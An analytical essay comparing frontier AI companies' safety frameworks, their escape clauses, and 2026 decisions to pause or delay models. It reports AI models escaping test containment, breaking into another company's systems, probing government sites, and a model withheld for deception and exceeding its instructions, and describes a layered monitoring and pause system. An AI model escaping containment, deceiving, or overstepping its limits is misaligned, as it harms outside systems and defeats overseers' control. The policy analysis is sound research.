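Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve it first. This is a real check on the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use.

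Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company need not publish the new version until the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 doesn't require advance notice either, since it gives a developer 30 days after a change to publish the new framework and the reasons for it. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is the better starting point for a reader who wants to know what a court could enforce.

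An appendix contains the only promises to delay a model. They depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
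| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table leaves out, but does not promise to. In arguing for the rewrite, Anthropic also treats a close race as likely, so its promises to delay are weakest where it expects to need them most.

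The research threshold shows that a rule with a number in it can still leave much to judgement. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the usual annual improvement is ninefold, and a doubled pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). The company must also find it plausible that automated research caused much of the change, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

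Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after that revision. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied a pace of 1.97 times normal, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

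On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, which the threshold's definition allows. If the July revision was an attempt to avoid the threshold, it worked for only a few months.

Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better attacks on its own filters, and reports on all of these with outside review. None of these commitments requires it to stop. Version 2.2 would have called for security beyond ASL-3 for a model that sped up AI research this dramatically, and for a pause if Anthropic couldn't provide it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced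 models twenty days after the filing. Anthropic had reserved the right to do so, but the appendix did not oblige it to.

### Is an honest weak rule better than a strict one?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to study advanced models. It adds that governments had moved more slowly than it hoped, and that uncertain test results gave it a weak case for asking others to act. Some safeguards it might eventually need may also be beyond what any company can achieve. The research organisation RAND says its highest level of security against theft, meant to withstand the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

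Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it rejected this option as contrary to the policy's spirit. This would have been close to pure mimicry, because the policy would have kept every heading while the safeguards under them lacked substance.

Critics reply that a public promise is harder to break, even if it contains an exception. If Anthropic had released a model without the safeguards it had promised, it would have faced bad press and perhaps action from regulators. It will face less trouble if it admits to high risk deep in a Risk Report and then justifies the release. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may also weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, without publishing similar reports. And if the problem is that companies can't act alone, critics argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

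Williams and Freund share many of these worries, and their first reaction was negative. They changed their minds after comparing three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which they accept would leave it behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added little risk, even when that was false. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why, and publish more. They prefer this one because they never thought a pause likely and think a company should be honest about what it will do.

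Their argument is convincing if nobody intended to keep the promise, but weaker if the promise had some chance of changing a decision. If the old wording had, say, a 10 per cent chance of delaying a dangerous model, the extra candour gained by dropping it has to outweigh the loss of that chance. Anthropic gives the old policy more credit than that, since it believes the policy led it to build better filters. Anthropic also had more than three options. As Williams and Freund suggest, it could have replaced the promise with smaller ones that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain level of ability.

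A company that cared only about appearances would probably have left its policy alone in February 2026. The old text was more admired than the new one, it already contained the exception, and ambiguous tests would have let the company put off declaring a threshold crossed. Instead, the company gave up a promise in public and was accused of bad faith for it, which is odd behavior if the framework is mimicry meant to win legitimacy.

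But a cynical company might also withdraw a promise early, because that is less embarrassing than breaking it. The announcement about Opus 4.6 suggests that the old policy was about to become inconvenient. The rewrite is therefore only weak evidence against mimicry, and much stronger evidence that the policy has less power than before to stop a model.

Anthropic had argued that heavy penalties discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed. If so, lighter penalties should make it more candid, and that prediction has since come partly true. Nine months later, Anthropic declared a threshold crossed, based on forecasts. But the declaration appeared in a filing, where securities law punishes companies for hiding important risks from investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page. Securities law may therefore explain the declaration better than the new policy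 does. Readers also can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

### How OpenAI changed its rule for the most dangerous models

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. The wording for Critical models changed between the first version (December 2023) and the second (April 2025).

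Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk after accounting for its safeguards. It could release a model only if the score was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the score was High or lower. OpenAI therefore had to stop developing a model for as long as its score was Critical.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework rates a model by what it can do without safeguards. A model with High capability needs strong enough safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI hadn't yet specified what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and said it would "halt further development" until it had.

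The 2025 rule is stricter than the 2023 rule in that dangerous ability triggers a halt even if OpenAI believes its safeguards are excellent. But it is looser in that OpenAI can end the halt by writing a standard and deciding that it has met it. The strength of the halt depends on that standard, which nobody outside the company had seen when OpenAI made the promise. The 2023 rule also depended on OpenAI's own scoring, but it required the danger to come down.

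This soon stopped being hypothetical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, disclosed early signs that the company's coming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* confirmed this two weeks later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was already working on a new version of the framework by then. The change is hard to judge from outside because, although OpenAI had always needed to fill in the missing standard, it was now doing so while its first Critical model was waiting for release.

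The 2025 text is fairly clear on who decides. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of senior staff, makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy accepts or rejects it. A board committee can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, with no minimum notice to the public.

### What happens if a rival goes first

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

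Suppose OpenAI normally required a filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival released an equally capable model whose filter stops 40. An attacker would use the rival's model. OpenAI could argue that relaxing its filter to stop 60 would do little extra harm and would let more biologists get answers to innocent questions. Its filter would still stop more attempts than the rival's, and OpenAI would have met every condition.

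This reasoning works best for misuse, where one careless company can undo everyone else's caution. It works badly for the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make a second one harmless and may make it more dangerous. The reasoning also depends on the rival's product staying available. If the rival fixed its filter a month later, OpenAI's weaker one would become the easiest target, and the clause sets no date for restoring the old requirement.

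Still, OpenAI's clause is better than Anthropic's old footnote in that it sets a floor and requires a public announcement, so a reader can check whether OpenAI has used it openly. But nobody can check whether expecting to use the clause affects how hard the company works on safeguards in the meantime.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

The wording here is from 2025, before the American companies published fuller versions. It shows how much companies can differ in the ways they let themselves avoid their commitments.

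Google DeepMind sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches one for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with modest resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Staff must then write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before the model's public launch. That body could stop a release, but its members work for Google, and to apply the threshold they must estimate expected harm, on which honest experts may disagree widely. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list conditions for using that exception.

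Meta's framework of February 2025 has some of the plainest language about stopping. Under it, Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the listed catastrophes and Meta can't reduce the risk. But if two companies build equally dangerous models, neither model uniquely enables a catastrophe, because an attacker could use the other. The threshold therefore already contains an exception for when a competitor has an equally dangerous model, so Meta didn't need a separate one.

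xAI, Elon Musk's company, did what critics often ask for and used numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, a model may be released if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions about weapons, and if it lies less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Anyone with the test questions could check both. But a model that lies 49 per cent of the time would pass, and neither number measures how much damage the model could do if someone got past its refusals. This is a threshold that binds the company to the wrong thing, the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe.

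In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a consultancy. It has "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards and restricted release, and "red lines", which call for suspending development or release. On paper, these responses are as firm as any in the American frameworks. But the two organizations also wrote the framework as guidance for other developers, who are not obliged to follow it.

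| Developer and version | What could stop a model | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Promises to delay if it is far ahead, or if all rivals are careful | A close race with one careless rival |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A halt at Critical capability | OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An internal body rejects the safety case | Thresholds that rest on estimates of expected harm |
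| Meta, February 2025 | A halt if the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe | A rival's model that is just as dangerous |
| xAI, August 2025 | Failing a numerical test | The tests don't measure dangerous ability |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Crossing a red line | Guidance that no company has to follow |

### What a score for the text can tell us

The December 2025 study that gave the twelve frameworks a median of about 18 per cent is the most detailed attempt to grade them. In it, researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI turned standard practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria and marked each company's text against every one. The criteria fall under four headings: how the company finds risks, how it analyses and measures them, how it reduces them, and how it governs the whole process.

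The overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. In ratings that SaferAI had published in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Almost all the frameworks had the same faults. Companies rarely put a number on the risk they would accept and had no systematic way of looking for unforeseen dangers. Most of the frameworks mentioned stopping development, but they rarely specified the level of ability at which the company would pause.

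Nobody can yet calculate some of the missing numbers, and a company that invented a precise figure to satisfy a grader would raise its score while making its policy worse.

A total can also hide a critical failure. If each question in the checklist is worth 20 marks, a framework could get full marks for its threshold, response, decision-maker and exceptions, none for amendment, and still score 80 per cent. Yet it might never delay a launch, because the company could rewrite it overnight. Adding up marks makes sense when a high mark on one question can make up for a low mark on another, but in this checklist it can't.

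Scores also go out of date. The study graded Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in February 2026, so Anthropic's leading score is for a version that no longer applies. A new grader would have to take marks off for the dropped promise and might add some for Risk Reports. The new score still wouldn't show whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise, which was the main point in dispute.

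Any grading of text has the same problem. Northfield could hire a good lawyer, copy the best paragraph on each subject from its competitors, and raise its score from 18 to just over 50 per cent in a week, without running a new test or hiring a new engineer. Another company might have excellent security but a badly written framework, and score poorly. A low score does show that outsiders have little to hold the company to.

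## Checking whether companies kept promises and changed decisions

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework without the framework changing anything, as Northfield did when it launched Alder. A company could also break a promise by publishing a safety report three weeks late, but still have made the model safer because of the tests described in the report.

An outsider can check whether a company kept its promises by comparing them with its public actions. Checking whether a promise changed a decision is much harder, because the outsider has to work out what the company would have done without the promise.

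### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) is the most systematic check on whether companies kept their promises. It covers eight voluntary commitments, older than most frameworks, that sixteen companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models before release, report what the models can do, and protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

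OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

The scores counted only public evidence, so a company that scored zero for security may have excellent security that it doesn't disclose. Companies have a fair reason to be discreet about how they guard their models. But if a company promises security and discloses nothing, nobody outside can tell whether it kept the promise. A company could also raise its score by publishing more about what it already does.

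The Future of Life Institute's ratings of how well companies have kept the Seoul commitments have a similar weakness, because the top ratings rest on the companies' own survey answers. Both exercises help find promises a company has visibly neglected, but they are much less useful for telling apart two companies that both report having done everything.

### Late reports and a disputed release

Outsiders can easily tell whether a company published a safety report with its model. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without one. The company said the model beat some of its existing models on programming tests. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so needed no separate report.

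Google published its first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, explaining that it considered the first release experimental. In August 2025, about sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. xAI promised in February 2025 to finish its framework within three months, but published it in August.

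The most serious allegation is that OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required protections against the model itself misbehaving, that OpenAI had not put them in place, and that it had therefore also broken California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts indicated this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

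In three of these cases, the company argued that its promise didn't apply, which it could do because it had also decided what "frontier", "experimental" or an ambiguous clause meant. Anthropic, unusually, conceded a breach, though a very small one, when it admitted that it had once finished its evaluations three days late.

None of the late reports shows that a model was dangerous. But a safety report is partly meant to let outsiders object, and they can't do much with one published after millions of people have started using the model.

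### How OpenAI slowed down Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Astra became the first model to reach the highest threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. By then, OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason.

In July, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. By 30 July, chief executive Sam Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the first week of August, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down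 research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

OpenAI did not invoke the threshold until 7 August, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

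On 18 August OpenAI also disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. It had also built a new monitoring system, in which simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20 per cent.

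In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says most of the framework dates from 2023, when nobody had built a model close to its top thresholds.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, staff built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In a separate test run by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer.

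Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The first release came 27 days after the first public warning.

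In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be enough. Its actions in August are hard to compare with that promise. It never stopped all work on Astra, since training and tests that met the new rules continued. On 1 September, it declared in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra was therefore never officially both Critical and short of safeguards, so OpenAI never formally had to halt development.

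This may show caution, because OpenAI imposed restrictions more than three weeks before it was sure they were required. It may also confirm the weakness in the promise, because the company wrote the standard while the model was on hold and then judged that the model had met it.

### What made OpenAI slow down?

OpenAI says its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The dates it gives suggest that the breach led to some of the measures and the threshold led to others.

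| What OpenAI did | When | Did the threshold finding cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped advanced models from using code or internet tools in research clusters | Right after the July breach | No, the finding came later |
| Halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | After the breach, apparently from July | Probably not |
| Monitored all training and tests with tools, for its previous model's level and above | By 18 August | Probably not, since it covers models below the threshold |
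| Held back its largest run | Until 28 August | Possibly in part |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | From 7 August | Probably |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | Very probably |
| Limited access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities | September | Probably |

The two-week halt attracted the most attention, but it is poor evidence that the framework works. OpenAI's September account puts the halt after the breach, and Altman had already said that the breach forced a pause a week before the threshold finding. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also places the company's first halt in July. Fortune (2026) and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) present the slowdown as a response to the escape. The August announcement named both the breach and the threshold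 finding as causes without separating them, and didn't give the day the halt began.

The extra monitoring of Astra is much better evidence. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High, one level below Critical. After the breach, OpenAI monitored models of Sol's level during reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools. From 7 August, it monitored all of Astra's tool use. Both practices came from the same company after the same breach, and OpenAI attributes the difference to the threshold finding. A cautious company might have monitored its most capable model more closely anyway, but outsiders are unlikely to get much closer to a controlled comparison.

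The framework may also have helped OpenAI find out how capable Astra was before the release rather than after it. OpenAI had been testing its models against the cybersecurity threshold for years, so it had the tests ready when a model approached that threshold.

Even if the threshold worked, it may have worked too late. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that OpenAI's agents had already escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, although with safeguards deliberately lowered. Constantin adds that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

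This criticism applies to the framework as well as to the people running it. The framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical before Astra. A model below that threshold could therefore do real damage within OpenAI's testing programme even while the company fully followed the framework. The new monitoring rules partly address this because they start at Sol's level.

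How much the slowdown hurt OpenAI is disputed. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it kept selling its existing models, and Altman said he still expected to launch new ones soon and that the pause would affect only later releases. The 20 per cent for monitoring is a share of the computing power being monitored, so it is a smaller share of the company's total. If OpenAI used 30 of every 100 units of its computing power for monitored work, monitoring would add 6 units to its total. OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra before August, so outsiders cannot calculate how many days of sales it lost.

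Still, the pause came at a bad time for OpenAI. 刘 (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report in the Chinese financial press, notes that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Its revenue had risen 18 per cent in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. 刘 also reports that some internet users suspected "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that went badly, which outsiders couldn't distinguish from a real safety pause.

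OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its staff. Several senior people working on safety had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Freedman still considers the effort legitimate. Wanting to keep staff is compatible with that, because researchers threatening to leave over safety is one way a company comes to take its own rules seriously.

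The Preparedness Framework's threshold led to extra restrictions on one model and some delay to its release, so the framework was more than a signal. But the largest change in OpenAI's behaviour that summer, the slowdown in training, seems to have come mostly from the breach, an accident that the framework had not prevented.

### The September halt and the cancelled GPT-6.1

OpenAI halted training again on 25 September because of another escape five days earlier, which it judged less serious than the previous ones. The newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. OpenAI decided never to restart that training run and to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task.

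OpenAI's monitors had therefore caught something in time for staff to act, two months after the company failed to monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face. The response was less smooth than those times suggest. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Condon adds that OpenAI announced the halt only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company may have been responding to embarrassment as well as the alarm.

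Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had also become more persistent in completing its tasks. Customers want agents to be persistent, except when an agent meets a restriction it should respect.

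Scrapping Astra 6.1 went more clearly against OpenAI's commercial interest than any of its other decisions that year. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that it came just before the company's annual developer event, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson is unconvinced by the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to make its technology look impressively dangerous, because investors had been reacting badly to safety worries. However, OpenAI did not lose all of the model's value, since it plans to build later versions on the same base.

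It is less clear that the framework played a part. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. GPT-6.1 failed because of how it behaved, and deception is not one of those areas. Jain said the model had missed a bar but did not tie that bar to a threshold in the framework.

The framework could have mattered indirectly. OpenAI said the safeguards for a Critical model include a very high standard of good behaviour, because a model with Astra's skills could do serious harm without a human attacker. If GPT-6.1 was also Critical, which seems likely for a successor to Astra, its deception would have put it below the framework's standard. Only the company's records could show whether anyone in the meeting reasoned this way.

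The decision not to release GPT-6.1 also raises doubts about whether OpenAI had set the right bar for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, the company called Astra its most aligned model yet and reported that it never tried to attack surrounding systems in a test where Sol had tried to in 56 per cent of runs. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it was cancelling GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra, which customers were already using, carried out forbidden attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

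### Anthropic finds no need to pause, then delays

In mid-August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt, Anthropic argued that developers would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as they followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, but it believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause.

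This argument is reasonable in itself, because a company that already has protections in place gains little from a pause meant to create them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a related point when she praised OpenAI's halt. She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, not aim for a fixed delay. However, Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough, and a company that wanted to keep up with its rivals would have made the same argument.

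Anthropic's position shifted within weeks. By early September it had announced temporary changes to its pace and said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination between companies. 北京商报 lists measures Anthropic took in response to its own incidents, including moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and pausing nonessential training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that ad hoc decisions to slow down are not enough.

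On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a longer delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had recently decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company therefore put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei adds that no actual or suspected incident prompted the decision.

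The August argument concerned models Anthropic already had, and the November delay concerned a model it had yet to train, so the two are consistent. But no rule in Anthropic's framework required the delay, and crossing the AI research threshold earlier in November had not obliged the company to stop. By Amodei's account, the company set itself a new, higher standard and waited until it could meet it. That standard isn't public in any detail, so readers can't tell what would have made the delay longer or shorter.

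Amodei describes a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland, who belongs to the group, thinks this is a slight underestimate.

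On this estimate, the world gets back between 5 and 7 per cent of the six weeks (42 days) that Anthropic gave up. The share is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the next model can start late but from a better position.

In the same post, Lifland finds that another of Anthropic's measures could have a larger effect than the six-week delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this for as long as AI was speeding up AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait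 would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is larger than that of the six-week delay because the wait applies to every new model.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
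| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

These figures come from a single forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only time. Anthropic's stated purpose was to make its next model harder to steal and better behaved. Six weeks of security work would be very valuable if it prevented a theft, even though dangerous capabilities would arrive at almost the same date, whereas a six-month delay might achieve little if staff spent the time on other things.

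Anthropic could lose customers and part of its lead during a six-week delay, so the delay is decent evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously, but not of how much safer the world became.

Competition for recruits may cause such decisions to spread. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, rival companies soon become interested in it. The events of 2026 loosely fit this account, although OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. They fit DiMaggio and Powell's account of copying under uncertainty equally well. If companies were copying each other, later pauses would be weaker evidence of sincerity than the first, because by then a company that never paused would have stood out.

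### Records that would settle the question

The frameworks did not require most of the important decisions of 2026. The breach at Hugging Face, a later escape, a bar for deception and a newly raised standard for training all changed what a company did, but only the Astra finding clearly came from a published threshold. This is better than form without function, because the companies gave something up for safety. But companies can reverse a voluntary slowdown whenever they choose, and nobody can hold them to standards they haven't published.

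The companies have records about motives and timing that could help show whether the frameworks played a larger part internally.

| Decision | Records to look for | What would suggest that the framework caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training halt | The order to stop, with its date and stated reason | The order cites early results from Astra's threshold tests |
| Astra's delayed release | Launch plans from July and early August | A planned date that moved once the test results arrived |
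| Holding and restarting the largest run | Dated drafts of the new security rules, and checks of the run against them | Staff wrote the rules before they knew whether the run could meet them |
| Not releasing GPT-6.1 | The pass mark for deception, and sales forecasts | Staff set the pass mark under the framework before testing, and expected the model to sell well |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The training schedule from October, and delivery dates for chips and data | Everything else was ready in November, and the decision cites a rule in the policy |

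The launch plans and training schedules matter most, because a company that was waiting for chips in November gave up nothing by waiting until January. The sales forecasts for GPT-6.1 would also help show whether OpenAI held back a strong product or a disappointing one.

A company can easily write minutes that mention its framework, especially if it expects an investigator to read them. Logs that show when a computing cluster stopped one job and what it ran next are harder to stage. They would also show part of the cost of stopping, because a company that moved the chips to another profitable project within the hour lost less than one that left them idle or gave them to its safety researchers.

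Evidence of disagreement would be especially informative. If a product manager argued for launching Astra in August and lost because someone pointed to the Critical threshold, the framework changed the outcome. It probably didn't if everyone, including the chief executive, had already agreed to wait because of Hugging Face. OpenAI should have a record of any case in which its chief executive rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

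An investigator would also need the files on launches that went ahead, because a company will naturally draw attention to the models it delayed. Suppose that OpenAI's staff raised serious concerns about ten models over three years, and the company delayed two. A press release might mention only the two delays, but an investigator with all ten files would also see the eight launches that went ahead despite concerns. The framework may still have been sound in all ten cases if those eight concerns were mistaken, but the files should include the company's reasons for dismissing them.

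## Checking whether evaluations measure danger and affect decisions

An investigator with the complete file on a launch would still have to judge whether the test results were informative. Both companies could put a neat table of scores in a safety report, but OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because of test results, while Northfield released Alder after a test that couldn't show whether the model was dangerous.

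An evaluation starts from a threat. Testers choose a task to represent it, try to bring out the model's full ability, and score what the model does. Someone then estimates the risk from the score, and someone decides how to respond. A mistake at any of these steps can make the decision worthless, even if the other steps were done carefully.

| Step | How it can look rigorous and tell decision-makers nothing | What to look for in the safety report |
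|---|---|---|
| Threat | The report covers "biological risk" in general, so no result could count for or against a particular danger | Who the attacker is, what they already know and what they lack |
| Task | Hundreds of exam questions stand in for work at a laboratory bench | A reason to think that success at the task brings someone closer to doing harm |
| Full ability | Testers ask each question once and count a refusal as a failure | Time spent, tools provided, number of attempts, and whether testers switched off the safeguards |
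| Score | A figure with one decimal place comes from a dozen participants | The sample size, the margin of error, and scores for experts and for people without AI |
| Inference | Testers find "no conclusive evidence" of danger, using a test too small to provide any | A result that the company named in advance as dangerous |
| Decision | Managers fixed the launch date before the results arrived | Dates, and what the company would have done after a worse result |

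Even careful researchers can underestimate a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models working alone on a long virology task and scored every refusal as zero. The averages therefore depend on how often the models refused as well as on what they could do. An attacker who got around the refusals might have received much more help than the scores suggest.

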